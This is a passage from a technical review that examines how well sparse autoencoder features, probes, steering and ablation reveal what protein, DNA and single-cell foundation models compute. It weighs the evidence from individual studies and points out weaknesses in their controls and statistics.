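A fairer test in ESM-2 would use the feed-forward neurons and treat each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate detectors. It would compare these detectors with equal numbers of SAE features and random directions by counting the distinct concepts each set detects on held-out proteins. If the neurons did nearly as well as the features, researchers could skip training an SAE, and every analysis of the model would use the same detectors.

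## Tests of whether the models use the features

A feature can pass all of these controls, which show that its direction carries biological information, and still have no effect on the model's predictions. Later layers may not use that direction, or may get the same information from elsewhere in the activation. Suppose two numbers in an activation both equal a cell's sequencing depth, and the next layer depends only on the second. A linear probe on the first number recovers the depth perfectly, but changing that number does not change the output. To test whether a model uses a direction, researchers have to change it inside the running model and measure the effect on the output.

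### Swapping what a probe can decode

Zhang and colleagues did this with the six-layer transformers they had trained on gene expression themselves. They first approximated the model's prediction for each hidden gene with a short formula,

prediction ≈ gene's average + gene's offset + v₁u₁ + v₂u₂ + v₃u₃,

where the three u's describe the cell and the three v's describe how the gene responds to them. The formula reproduces about 80% of the variation in the model's predictions beyond the gene averages. The three u's, which the paper calls the cell state, therefore summarise much of what the model computes. Sequencing depth alone accounts for 68% of what they contribute.

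A linear probe recovered the cell state from the layer 5 activations with an R² of 0.87, compared with 0.51 in an untrained network. By the usual standards of probing, the model represents the cell state well. The researchers then took pairs of cells, replaced part of one cell's activations with the same part of the other's, and measured how much of the difference between the two cells' outputs the replacement transferred.

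| Part of the activation swapped | Share of the output difference transferred |
|---|---|
| All of it | 89% |
| Three random directions | 0.53% |
| The probe's three directions | 0.23% |

Three directions make up only about 1% of a 256-dimensional activation, so it is unsurprising that swapping random ones had a small effect. If the model relied on the probe's directions, swapping them should have transferred far more than swapping random ones, but it transferred less.

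The model does depend on sequencing depth. When the researchers randomly discarded half of a cell's visible counts, the formula predicted the changes in the model's output well (R² of 0.78). A likely reason the swap failed is that the other 253 dimensions still contain the original cell's depth, and later layers can get it from there. The probe may also have found directions that are good for decoding but that later layers barely use.

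A direct search for directions that transfer the output found small subspaces in late layers that transferred more than the whole activation did. But in untrained networks, learned subspaces reached up to 172% of the effect of swapping the whole activation. A successful swap therefore needs an untrained control, as does a good annotation match.

This experiment tested probes rather than SAE features. An SAE's decoder directions are trained to reconstruct the activation, so removing an active feature at least removes part of what the activation contains. Whether removing that part affects the output still has to be tested for each feature.

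### Steering glycine predictions in InterPLM

Steering changes a feature's strength and lets the rest of the model run. Simon and Zou kept the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct and added it back after the change, so the new activation is

x′ = x + (f′ − f)d,

where f and f′ are the feature's old and new strengths and d is its direction. Reconstruction errors therefore can't account for the result.

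They used the features for glycine at every third position, as in collagen, because the outcome is easy to measure. The experiment had four steps:

1. The model received a sequence of seven residues: methionine, glycine, two prolines, a hidden residue and two more prolines. The hidden residue is three positions after the glycine, where a collagen-like pattern would have the next one.
2. At the visible glycine only, the researchers set a periodic-glycine feature to a chosen strength, measured relative to the highest strength observed in natural proteins.
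3. They ran the remaining layers and recorded the predicted probability of glycine at each position.
4. They repeated this for three periodic features and, as a comparison, three features that respond to glycine regardless of any repetition.

Raising the periodic features made glycine more likely at the steered position and at the hidden one. In longer tests, the effect continued over several further repeats but weakened with distance. The ordinary glycine features affected only the steered position.

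The comparison is well chosen because both groups of features respond to glycine. If steering any glycine feature made the model predict more glycine everywhere, the second group should have had the same effect. The result also shows that later layers pass the periodic signal from one residue to another, which matching features to annotations could not show.

Simon and Zou's steering experiment is small, with six features and a very simple sequence. Steering also shows only what a feature can do when someone sets its strength, and a model could respond to an artificially strong signal that rarely affects its predictions on natural proteins. Removing the features while the model processes real collagen sequences would test more directly whether it normally uses them, much as Setlur and colleagues did for predicted contacts. Simon and Zou note that more complex concepts will be harder to steer,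 partly because success is harder to define.

### Steering a predicted structure

Parsan and colleagues tried to use an SAE feature to change the shape that ESMFold predicts. The feature came from a Matryoshka SAE on the last layer of the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2. It is one of only about 20 features in the smallest nested dictionary, and it correlates strongly with how hydrophobic (water-repelling) a residue is. Hydrophobic residues tend to sit in a protein's core, so weakening this feature might lead ESMFold to predict a more exposed structure.

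The test protein was myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle. As in their reconstruction test, the researchers kept only the last layer's activations, to which they added the feature's direction multiplied by −0.275. ESMFold still received the correct amino-acid sequence. The predicted surface area accessible to water rose 31.5%, from 8,370 to 11,009 square ångströms.

| What the researchers steered | Strength | Change in surface area |
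|---|---|---|
| Hydrophobicity feature | −0.275 | +31.5% |
| Same feature, opposite direction | +0.208 | −0.2% |
| Same feature, opposite direction | +0.346 | +2.4% |
| Same feature, opposite direction | +0.693 | +16.1% |
| Four randomly chosen features | −0.069 to −0.693 | −0.5% to +0.4% |

The direction of steering clearly matters at moderate strengths, which suggests a specific effect. Steering the feature upwards also made ESM-2 predict more hydrophobic amino acids, as expected. But the surface area didn't shrink, and at the highest strength it grew by 16%. Strong steering in either direction may loosen the predicted structure, so some of the 31.5% could reflect damage to the structure rather than a change in hydrophobicity.

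Steering changed the structure considerably compared with removing the other layers. The steered structure had an RMSD of 2.76 ångströms, whereas removing the other layers shifted the prediction by only 0.19 ångströms in the same case study. The paper calls the disruption from steering minimal because it is similar to ESMFold's typical error, but the effect of removing the other layers is a more relevant comparison.

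The random-feature control is weak evidence because three of the four features changed the surface area by exactly 0.00% at every strength tested. Adding a vector to the activation should normally change the output at least slightly, so these zeros leave some doubt about whether the control steering took effect. The table of controls also lists increases of 113% to 137% for the hydrophobicity feature, including 128% at a quarter of the strength used in the main experiment. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy with the main experiment. The control runs may also have let ESMFold use the altered sequence, which the paper says produces larger increases.

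The experiment is reasonable evidence that ESMFold responds to this direction, but it covers one feature in one protein. It also doesn't show that an SAE was needed to find the direction. Parsan and colleagues acknowledge that a supervised probe for hydrophobicity, or steering a smaller model, might produce the same effect. Steering by the same amount along a probe direction would show whether a probe is enough, and a random direction would be a better control than a feature that may be inactive.

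### Removing features from Geneformer and scGPT

Kendiukhov tested 50 well-annotated features from layer 11 of Geneformer by ablation. For each feature, he set its strength to zero in 200 cells, ran layers 12 to 17, and recorded the change in the model's output scores at every gene. He then compared the genes that belong to the feature's annotation with all the others:

specificity = |average change at annotated genes| / |average change at other genes|.

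| | Geneformer, layer 11 | scGPT, layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Median specificity | 2.36 | 0.98 |
| Features above 2 | 30 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

In Geneformer, removing a feature changes the output, usually more at the annotated genes. But the labelling method alone makes this larger change likely, because removing a feature takes away the most at the genes where it is most active, and those genes also determine its annotation. Even a poorly labelled feature would tend to score above 1. A fairer test would compare annotated genes with other genes on which the feature is equally active.

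The formula can also exaggerate specificity because it averages the changes before discarding their signs. If half of the other genes go up by 0.1 and half go down by the same amount, their average change is zero and the ratio is infinite. The highest score, 114.5, belongs to a feature for cell differentiation whose average effect was −0.208 on annotated genes and +0.002 on the rest. A feature for the mitotic spindle had a much larger effect on its annotated genes (−2.799) but scored only 7.6, because its average effect on other genes was −0.367. Averaging the absolute values of the changes would be more reliable.

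Unlike Simon and Zou, Kendiukhov replaced the whole activation with the edited reconstruction. The SAE explains 81.6% of the variance at layer 11, so the replacement also removes whatever the SAE didn't reconstruct. Kendiukhov doesn't say whether the comparison run had the same reconstruction error. If it didn't, the measured changes combine the effects of the feature and the error.

In scGPT, removing a feature affected annotated genes no more than others. Kendiukhov attributes this to the input. He had not saved the cells' original expression values when extracting the activations, so he set the expression of every gene to 1.0. His explanation is plausible, because the input then showed which genes a cell expresses but not how strongly, and the features might not have been active where they usually are. But it has not been tested. Repeating the ablations with real expression values would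 test it. Until then, the result is weak evidence on whether scGPT uses its features.

### Mapping how features affect one another

Two studies from March 2026 extended the ablations to connections between features. In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Kendiukhov (2026) removed one feature at a time, ran each later layer's activations through that layer's SAE, and recorded which features changed. A change counted as an edge between two features if it was consistent and larger than half a standard deviation. Across four experiments, Kendiukhov traced 30 well-annotated features in each of several layers of Geneformer and scGPT and found 96,892 edges.

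In the main Geneformer experiment, 80% of the edges were negative, meaning that removing the earlier feature weakened the later one. The paper calls these edges "inhibitory", which is easy to misread because the earlier feature was supporting the later one.

Much of this support may require no computation. A direction removed from the residual stream at layer 0 stays missing at layer 5 unless a layer in between restores it. Any later feature whose direction overlaps with the missing one will weaken, even if the layers in between did nothing with it. This could also explain why the effects of layer-0 features persist to layer 17. Holding the later layers' updates at their original values during the ablation would show how many edges come from this carry-over.

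Kendiukhov offers several signs that the edges are biologically meaningful. About 53% of the Geneformer edges between annotated features connect features that share an annotation, and the figure for scGPT is nearly the same. Kendiukhov describes this as far above chance but gives no chance level. An annotated Geneformer feature has about eight terms on average. If each term had a 9% chance of also belonging to the source feature, 53% of pairs would share at least one (1 − 0.91⁸ ≈ 0.53). The chance could well be that high, because the source features were chosen for their rich annotations and some edges share more than 140 terms.

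The share rose to 69% with SAEs trained on several tissues, and was the same for leukaemia cells and healthy tissue. The paper concludes that this measure depends on the dictionary and not on the cells. If so, the measure is poor evidence about the model's computation, which does depend on the cells.

A second sign is that 91% to 95% of the features affected by ablation also tend to be active alongside features in the earlier layer. Nearly every feature has such a link, and comparing the study's counts with the number of live features in Kendiukhov's atlas shows that the agreement between the two methods is almost exactly what random selection would produce.

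| Layers | Affected features with a co-activation link | All live features with such a link |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 90.6% | 89.6% |
| 5 to 11 | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| 11 to 17 | 91.7% | 91.8% |

Because removing a feature can only affect later layers, all 300 edges from DNA-damage features to cell-cycle features had to run from an earlier layer to a later one. The paper also describes this direction as in line with the biological order of events.

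A comparison between Geneformer and scGPT is more convincing. Kendiukhov labelled each edge by the biological processes at its two ends and found 1,142 pairs of processes connected in both models. Randomly reassigning the labels gave about 107. The shared pairs need not reflect gene regulation, since both models learned from similar data, and genes that are active together in cells could produce the same pairs.

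Kendiukhov used the edges to make predictions about individual genes, which did little better than chance when compared with CRISPRi experiments. The predicted direction of change was right for 56.4% of 282,250 gene pairs, and the predicted size was almost unrelated to the measured size (rank correlation 0.04). Even 56.4% may overstate the agreement, because unrelated predictions would match 56% of the time if, for example, 80% of the predictions and 60% of the measured changes were decreases (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4). Only 36 of 599 suppressed genes had significantly more responsive genes among their predicted targets than expected, and false positives alone would produce about 30.

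### A complete map of one layer

The circuit-tracing study followed only features with good annotations, which could bias the map towards familiar biology. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) therefore traced all 4,065 sufficiently active features in layer 5 of Geneformer, using 20 cells and measuring the effects in layers 6, 11 and 17. This produced 1,393,850 edges. The median feature had about 284 edges, while 72 "hubs" had more than 1,000.

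The paper calls this a 27-fold expansion over an earlier map, which it describes as having 30 features and 52,116 edges. According to the circuit-tracing study, those edges came from 120 features in four layers. The two maps also differ in how many later layers and cells were measured, so the ratio has no clear meaning.

The top 20 hubs are not unusually likely to lack a biological annotation. Eight of them (40%) have none, compared with 46% of all traced features, which would give about nine in a random 20. The abstract emphasises the 40% figure and presents it as evidence of bias in earlier work. A study restricted to annotated features would still have missed those eight hubs.

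It is also unclear what makes a feature a hub. Removing a feature that is active on many genes, or very strongly active, will disturb more of the network. Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect when they deleted genes from a cell's input. In untrained networks, a gene's frequency and expression level, along with the number of genes in the input, explained 93% to 96% of how far the cell's average activation moved. In trained networks, they still explained between a quarter and a half. A map of hubs needs a similar correction for how often and how strongly each feature is active, as well as a comparison with random directions of equal size.

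### Redundancy and combined ablations

If several features carry the same information, removing one may have little effect even though the model uses that information. Kendiukhov tested this by removing features in groups of three and comparing the combined effect with the sum of the separate effects. The combined effect averaged 59% of the sum for three features from the same pathway and about 75% for pairs. Removing the third feature usually had little further effect once the other two were gone.

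The paper interprets this as redundancy that increases as more features are removed. A chain of features would produce the same pattern, and each group contained features from layers 0, 5 and 11. If the first feature affects the output only through the second, removing both has no more effect than removing the second alone, even though neither duplicates the other. The one group that mixed two pathways had a ratio of 56%, no higher than the single-pathway groups, which also suggests that the effect isn't specific to features with the same biological role. Removing several features from the same layer would distinguish redundancy from chains.

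### Steering cells towards maturity

The same study steered 14 features that are more active in mature immune cells than in immature ones. It multiplied each feature's strength by five in immature cells and measured whether the output became more similar to the gene expression of mature cells.

| Layer | Features tested | Average shift in similarity | Cells that shifted towards maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
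| 0 | 5 | −0.0028 to +0.0003 | 8% to 54% |
| 5 | 2 | −0.0008 and +0.0028 | 43% and 91% |
| 11 | 4 | −0.0015 to −0.0002 | 0% to 44% |
| 17 | 3 | +0.0010 to +0.0025 | 100% |

Kendiukhov concludes that late layers push cells towards maturity, while earlier ones mostly push them away. The shifts are tiny on a scale where 1 would be a change from unrelated to identical, and Kendiukhov acknowledges that their biological significance is uncertain. The test included only three features from the last layer, and if each were equally likely to push in either direction, all three would push towards maturity one time in eight. The largest shift towards maturity came from layer 5, so a feature's layer doesn't reliably predict which way it pushes cells.

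The 100% consistency at layer 17 probably reflects where the researchers intervened more than a special role for late layers in cell development. Layer 17 is the last layer, so only the final output step processes the change. Adding the same direction there should alter the output scores in much the same way in every cell. At earlier layers, the effect passes through many more computations that depend on the rest of the cell.

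### Transcoders and circuits in protein models

Ablation shows that one feature affects another but not how. Transcoders are designed to show the intermediate steps. Each one takes the input to part of a layer, usually the feed-forward block, and predicts that part's output from a few active features. Researchers can then replace that part with the transcoder and use its weights to calculate how much each feature contributes to later ones.

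With a separate transcoder for each layer, a signal that lasts through ten layers may need ten features. A cross-layer transcoder avoids this by letting a feature contribute to the predicted output of its own layer and every later one. For layer l, the prediction is

ŷₗ = D₁→ₗ f₁ + D₂→ₗ f₂ + … + Dₗ→ₗ fₗ,

where f₁ is the list of feature strengths at layer 1, and the matrix D₁→ₗ converts those strengths into a contribution to layer l. Training fits all the layers together, with a penalty or limit that keeps few features active. The method needs many more weights than an SAE because each feature has a separate output direction for every later layer.

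ProtoMech (2026) applies cross-layer transcoders to ESM-2. With the transcoders substituted in, the model recovers 82% to 89% of its original performance on classifying protein families and predicting protein function. The researchers also found small circuits that use less than 1% of the features and retain up to 79% of the performance. This is a much more demanding test than matching features to annotations, because features that didn't help with prediction would not sustain this performance.

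The 79% is a best case, and how to interpret it depends on the task. If a model chose between two equally common classes with 95% accuracy, random guessing would retain 53% of that accuracy. Identifying protein families should also be relatively easy with a small circuit, since Adams and colleagues found many features in ESM-2 that each respond to one family. Predicting hidden amino acids, the task ESM-2 was trained on, would probably require many more features.

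A transcoder could recover ESM-2's performance without following the same steps, because it learns to imitate outputs and could find a shortcut that ESM-2 does not take. The imitation is also incomplete, since the transcoder loses 11% to 18% of performance. To check a circuit, researchers can predict the effect of changing one of its features, then make the corresponding change in ESM-2. If the predictions hold, the circuit probably describes steps that ESM-2 takes.

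ProGenMech extends this work to ProGen, a family of models that generate proteins one amino acid at a time. These models suit circuit tracing because each step has a single prediction to explain. For single-cell data, *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) traces circuits in Cell2Sentence, a language model that receives each cell as a list of gene names. Some of the circuits resemble known biological mechanisms. As with Kendiukhov's edges, the resemblance is encouraging but needs to be compared with the level expected by chance, because a large graph of labelled features will contain some familiar sequences of events.

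### Motifs that gate domain recognition

*Mechanistic Evidence that Motif-Gated Domain Recognition Drives Contact Prediction in Protein Language Models*, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst, proposes that features in early layers of ESM-2 detect short sequence motifs and gate later features, which recognise an entire domain and help the model predict which residues touch. Gating means that without the motif, the domain feature stays weak even if most of the domain's sequence is intact.

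If a motif feature in ESM-2 activates a domain feature that contributes to the predicted contacts, removing the motif feature should weaken both the domain feature and the contacts, and restoring it should bring both back. Removing an equally active feature for an unrelated motif should do neither. These predictions make the mechanism easier to disprove than a general claim that two features are connected. The mechanism would also help explain how ESM-2 can predict contacts from a single sequence, because once the model recognises a domain, it can use what it learned in training about that domain's usual contacts. It would then have trouble with a new fold that contains no familiar motif.

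The main uncertainty is how common the mechanism is. Tracing a circuit in detail is laborious, so these studies use a few example proteins, and domains with clear motifs are the easiest to study. Parsan and colleagues' SAEs missed most annotated motifs. If the model doesn't represent those motifs either, many domains may depend on something other than a short, named motif.

### A familiar circuit for repeats

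Another approach is to check whether a protein model contains a circuit that is well understood in language models. The best-known example involves induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. If a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada", an induction head attends to the word that followed the first "Ada" and makes "Lovelace" more likely. Proteins also contain many repeated segments, but evolution has usually altered the copies, so a model needs to recognise approximate repeats as well as exact ones.

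*Induction Meets Biology* (2026) found a related mechanism in protein language models. Early components first build up information about each residue's position and surroundings. Induction heads then attend to the matching residue in another copy of the repeated segment and increase the predicted probability of that amino acid. The mechanism for approximate repeats includes the one for exact repeats and adds protein-specific parts, such as neurons that respond to groups of similar amino acids. These help the model align two copies even where a mutation has replaced one amino acid with a similar one.

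Repeats make unusually good ground truth because researchers can construct them. They can copy a segment, hide one residue and know which amino acid the other copy has at that position, without relying on a database. They can also change one copy at a time and measure when the prediction fails. Brixi and colleagues used a similar approach in their test with a CRISPR array but did not trace the circuit behind the feature.

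The repeat study is good evidence that a type of circuit found in language models can also develop in models trained on proteins. It is weaker evidence about SAEs, because the circuit's main components are attention heads and neurons. Copying from an earlier example is useful in almost any sequence, so one would expect this circuit to carry over more readily than one for grammar or factual recall. The neurons for similar amino acids are the more distinctive finding, because they perform a biological step with no exact counterpart in the language-model circuit. The researchers identified these neurons without a dictionary of features.

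## Prediction and discovery with the features

A feature is useful to a biologist if it improves on what researchers can already do, either by helping them predict a protein's properties or by pointing to something the databases lack. A feature can match an annotation and affect the model's output without doing either. For prediction, the obvious baseline is the raw activation. An SAE computes its features from that activation, so they can't add information, but they may make the existing information easier for a simple classifier to use.

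### Predicting function from a few measurements

Protein engineers often have laboratory measurements for only a few dozen variants of a protein and want to predict how well other variants will work. A classifier trained on raw activations may need many examples, because each dimension may mix many properties and the classifier has to find the right combination. SAE features could help if one of them corresponds to the relevant property, since a few examples might then be enough to identify it.

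Tsui, Talreja and Aghazadeh (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Low-N Protein Function Prediction and Design*, tested whether SAE features help predict protein function from few measurements. They used six published datasets covering five proteins, each with measurements for thousands of variants. For each dataset, they fine-tuned the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 on related sequences and trained an SAE on layer 24, with 4,096 features, 128 of them active per residue. They averaged each feature's strength over the whole protein, fitted a linear model to a few measured variants, and checked how well it ranked the others. They did the same with the raw activations and with ESM-2's output scores.

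| Input to the linear model | 8 variants | 24 variants | 96 variants | 384 variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Raw activations | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| ESM-2's output scores | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.55 |

The figures are rank correlations on randomly chosen test variants, averaged over the six datasets. Before rounding, the SAE features score 0.01 to 0.03 higher than the raw activations. With eight training variants, repeated runs with the SAE features on the same dataset had a standard deviation of 0.15 to 0.19. With 24 training variants, two thirds of the difference comes from one protein, green fluorescent protein, for which ESM-2's output scores did better than both the features and the raw activations.

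Tsui and colleagues report that the SAE won 67% of these comparisons, or 16 of 24, though three of those wins are ties to two decimal places. They also ran harder tests, such as predicting the effects of mutations at positions absent from the training data. The SAE won 58% of all comparisons. No method did well when trained only on variants worse than the natural protein and tested on better ones.

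If sparsity reduced the number of examples needed, the lead should be largest with eight variants and shrink as the data grows. The lead nearly vanishes at 384 variants, but it is no larger at eight than at 96. The design also made it hard for sparsity to help. Averaging over a whole protein leaves many more features non-zero than at any single residue, and the researchers then used ridge regression, which spreads weight over many inputs. A method that selects only a few features, such as the lasso, would test the idea more directly.

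*MotifAE* reports a larger gain from selecting features, but with far more data. It used stability measurements for 285 protein domains to choose which 1,404 of 40,960 features to keep. On 127 domains with less than 30% sequence identity to the training domains, the median rank correlation with measured stability rose from 0.44 to 0.61. The unmodified ESM-2 scored 0.43 but was not trained on stability data, so the improvement may come mostly from the measurements. Using the same measurements to select among ESM-2's own dimensions would show how much the SAE contributes.

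### Probes that explain their predictions

Adams and colleagues compared linear probes on SAE features with probes on raw ESM-2 activations in four tasks: predicting a protein's secondary structure, its location in the cell, its melting temperature, and whether hamster cells can produce it. The SAE probes were better at secondary structure in most layers, and otherwise the two performed similarly. The paper gives the margins only in a graph. Secondary structure is also the only task with a label for each residue, so the probes for the other three tasks used features averaged over the whole protein.

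An SAE probe's largest weights also suggest what its predictions depend on. The melting-temperature data covered 48,000 proteins from 13 species. In layer 24, the features that most raised the predicted temperature respond to arginine, tyrosine and leucine, and those that most lowered it respond to glutamine, aspartic acid and threonine. The probe therefore seems to rely largely on how much of each amino acid a protein contains, which would explain why larger models don't do better at this task. A probe trained on amino-acid counts alone could confirm this reliance.

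In data on the production of 2,165 human proteins in hamster cells, the feature that best predicted failure responds to an ATP-binding site. Adams and colleagues suggest that proteins with this site may disrupt the cell's metabolism by interacting with ATP, which supplies much of the cell's energy. The feature might instead mark a family of proteins that are hard to produce for some other reason, such as their size. The probe can't distinguish these explanations, but disabling the ATP-binding site and checking whether production improves could help to do so.

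### Predicting what an enzyme does

*Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* used 4,868 bacterial and archaeal enzymes from Swiss-Prot, divided into 161 classes by the reaction they carry out. The researchers trained a linear classifier on 3,894 of them and tested it on the other 974. They compared it with a classifier based on strings of three amino acids and with BLASTp, a standard program that finds similar sequences so a researcher can copy the best match's label.

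| Method | Correct first guess | Correct class in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Three-letter strings | 57.3% | 68.8% |
| BLASTp | 80.5% | 82.7% |
| SAE, identity of the 64 strongest features | 78.9% | 88.5% |
| SAE, average strength of every feature | 83.4% | 89.9% |
| SAE, both combined | 85.6% | 90.5% |

BLASTp found no match for 123 of the test enzymes, which count as failures. For the other 851, its top five included the correct class 95% of the time. The simplest SAE version did so for 62% of the 123 unmatched enzymes. Using BLASTp wherever it found a match and this SAE version elsewhere would give a combined figure of 90.5%, the same as the best SAE version alone. So the features are mainly useful for enzymes with no recognisable relative in the training set.

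The study has no baseline that uses ESMC's raw activations, so it doesn't test the claim in its discussion that sparse features can match or exceed them. The results therefore show that ESMC contains useful information about enzymes, but not that the SAE makes that information more useful. The reported accuracies are also inconsistent. For the simplest SAE version, the overall accuracy is 88.5%, but the accuracies for enzymes grouped by similarity to the training enzymes average about 70% when weighted by the reported group sizes.

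In a harder test, each of the 60 largest classes was held out in turn, and the classifier had to assign its members to one of seven broad types of enzyme. It was right 47.7% of the time with the SAE features and 26.6% with the three-letter strings. Always predicting "hydrolase", the most common type, would be right for about 23% of the dataset. This is good evidence that the features generalise beyond the classes used in training, though the raw activations might do just as well.

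The paper also presents the features as reasons for each prediction. GPT-5's description of the best single feature for hydrolases mentions the catalytic triad, three residues that carry out the reaction in many of these enzymes. But the feature's mutual information with the enzyme type is only 0.025, so knowing the feature's value removes at most about 5% of the uncertainty over whether an enzyme is a hydrolase. The classifier must combine many features, so naming one or two as the reason for a prediction would be misleading.

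In DNA, the closest comparison is the prophage test by Lindsey and colleagues, where a single Evo 2 feature nearly matched a classifier trained on the whole activation. An informal test in CAIRN Institute's *Can a DNA Language Model Tell You Where a Gene Starts?* (2026) suggests the features are less useful for regulation. They separated promoters from genes well in thale cress (AUROC of 0.89) but hardly at all in humans (0.55) or mice (0.50). They also failed to predict whether a regulator switches a gene on or off (0.51), although with 50 genes of each kind that estimate has a margin of error of about 0.11.

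### Probes in language models

Researchers have compared SAE probes with strong baselines more thoroughly in language models. Adams and colleagues cited work from 2024 in which probes on SAE features matched those on raw activations and sometimes beat them. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a 2025 paper by Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, tested SAE probes on 113 classification datasets and under harder conditions, such as few examples, unbalanced classes or incorrect labels. A short list of meaningful features ought to help most in these conditions. SAE probes won on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods and using validation data to choose among them all did not reliably improve the results.

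Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion that year. An ordinary linear probe detected harmful intent in users' prompts almost perfectly, while probes on SAE features did worse on kinds of prompt they weren't trained on.

The selection procedure used by Kantamneni and colleagues also matters for the protein results, because an engineer with 24 measured variants has to choose a method before knowing which will work best. If the SAE wins 58% of comparisons by small margins, and the engineer can't predict which ones, having it as an option adds little. No protein study has yet repeated this test, but the results so far resemble those for language models, with SAE features roughly matching the raw activations and seldom clearly beating them.

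Kenny Peng and colleagues argued for using SAEs for discovery in a 2025 position paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. When researchers already know the concept, they can collect labelled examples and train a probe on the whole activation, whereas an SAE feature learned without those labels may have split the concept or lost part of it. Researchers can't train a probe for an unknown concept because they have no labels, but an SAE still gives them a list of candidates to inspect.

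By this argument, SAEs could be worth training even if they do poorly as classifiers, but that doesn't establish that their candidates are good. Some will be artefacts of the dictionary, and checking them takes an expert's time. Other unsupervised methods can also supply candidates. In AIDO.Cell, for example, independent component analysis matched gene functions about as specifically as the SAE did. Whether SAEs are good for discovery therefore depends on how many of their candidates are real.

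### From an active feature to an annotation

Simon and Zou show how an SAE can suggest missing entries in Swiss-Prot. The procedure has four steps:

1. Find a feature that closely matches an annotation in labelled proteins.
2. List the proteins where the feature is strongly active but the label is absent.
3. Compare the region around the active residues with the same region in labelled proteins.
4. Look for independent evidence that the unlabelled protein has the site or domain.

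They describe three examples.

| Feature | Proposed annotation | Evidence from outside Swiss-Prot |
|---|---|---|
| f/939 | A Nudix box | InterPro lists a Nudix motif in the protein |
| f/436 | A peptidase S1 domain, found in many protein-cutting enzymes | InterPro lists this domain in the protein |
| f/9046 | Binding sites for magnesium and a sugar-carrying molecule | None |

For f/939 and f/436, InterPro confirms that the motif or domain occurs somewhere in the protein, but not that it lies where the feature is active. Because InterPro already contained this information, a curator could have found both gaps without an SAE by comparing the two databases.

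The third proposal goes further because no database lists the proposed sites. Feature f/9046 is active in bacterial glycosyltransferases, most of which have no annotated binding sites. One of them does, and its annotated residues are next to those where the feature is active. Simon and Zou used that protein to propose sites at the corresponding positions in the others, and they note that these still need validation. Curators already transfer annotations between similar proteins in much the same way. The feature could improve on this practice if it identified corresponding residues in proteins too different for ordinary alignment, but the paper doesn't test whether it does.

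Three chosen examples can't show how often the procedure works. Researchers could measure this by taking an old release of Swiss-Prot, listing the labels each feature would add, and counting how many appear in later releases with experimental evidence. Running InterPro and BLASTp on the same old release would show whether the features find anything these tools miss.

### Repaired entries, unexplained features and new facts

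The Nudix and peptidase cases filled gaps in a database, where a record omitted a motif or domain that biologists already knew. Filling these gaps is useful, especially for the billions of proteins that curators will never examine, but it doesn't add to what biologists know about proteins in general. Similarly, the viral enhancer found in Nucleotide Transformer's training data revealed an error in the data rather than a fact about a genome.

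An unexplained feature needs further study before it can count as a discovery. Adams and colleagues suggest that their alanine feature, one of the predictors for cell membranes, could reflect a bias in the training data, a fault in the SAE or ESM-2, or an undiscovered mechanism. The same uncertainty applies to the unannotated hub features that Kendiukhov found in Geneformer.

*MotifAE* offers a more systematic way to turn unexplained features into hypotheses. Its SAE has an extra training term that encourages each feature to activate with similar strength on nearby residues, because motifs usually cover several residues. The researchers collected the stretches of 5 to 30 residues where each feature is active, aligned them, and counted how often each amino acid occurs at each position. This gives a sequence pattern that biologists can search for in other proteins, even if no database describes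 it.

The researchers checked the features against 270 experimentally verified motifs. The best feature for each motif had a median AUROC of 0.88 for distinguishing residues inside the motif from those outside, compared with 0.80 for an SAE without the extra term. These scores are somewhat optimistic because they chose the best of 40,960 features for each motif on the same data they used for scoring.

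Feature f27416 shows why a good match isn't enough to propose a new site. It matches 17 different motifs, all at the end of the protein chain. It is active in 96% of proteins with a known motif there, but also in 39% of randomly chosen proteins. Some of those may have undiscovered motifs, but the feature could also respond to something common near the ends of proteins. A biologist can't determine from its activity alone which of the 17 motifs is present, if any.

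Researchers need evidence from the protein or cell itself to establish a new biological fact. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* reports features that mark previously uncharacterised residues as possible stabilisers. These residues remain candidates until someone mutates them and measures the nanobody's melting temperature.

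### Laboratory tests

A brief literature search found no study of proteins, DNA or single cells that derived a prediction from an SAE feature and then tested it in a new laboratory experiment. Biohub reported that proteins designed with its ESMC release bind their targets in the laboratory, but its announcement doesn't connect these designs to SAE features. *Genome-Factory* (2025), a software library for genomic models, describes its SAE module as an initial step rather than a validated tool.

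Several studies have instead tested predictions against existing measurements. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* counted the positions at which a mutation weakens a feature linked to a functional annotation, such as an ATP-binding site. The more positions affected, the more function the mutated protein had lost in published experiments. The method was not trained on those measurements, so this is a fair test of the prediction. In single cells, Kendiukhov compared predictions from feature circuits with existing CRISPRi data and found that the predictions did little better than chance.

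Tsui and colleagues came closest to testing designs. They took linear models trained on 24 variants, strengthened the features with the largest weights, and used ESM-2 to generate 50 new sequences for each of the six datasets, with up to five mutations per sequence. For five datasets, they used a neural network trained on the laboratory data to estimate how well each design would work. The sixth dataset covers the possible combinations of amino acids at four positions in GB1, a small antibody-binding domain, so they could look up measured values.

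| Method of designing GB1 variants | Average measured fitness | Best of 50 designs |
|---|---|---|
| Steering SAE features | 0.67 | 3.89 |
| Searching with raw activations | 0.08 | 1.69 |
| Searching with ESM-2's output scores | 0.15 | 1.69 |
| Random mutations | 0.33 | 3.61 |

Steering did best, but random mutation produced a variant almost as good, and both searches based on ESM-2 did worse than random on average. Those searches looked for sequences that scored highly under a model trained on only 24 examples, and such searches tend to find sequences whose scores are wrongly high. Steering passed each change through ESM-2, which may have kept the mutations more plausible. Its advantage could therefore come from the search procedure rather than the features. Steering along a direction found by a probe on the raw activations, with ESM-2 again producing the sequences, would test this.

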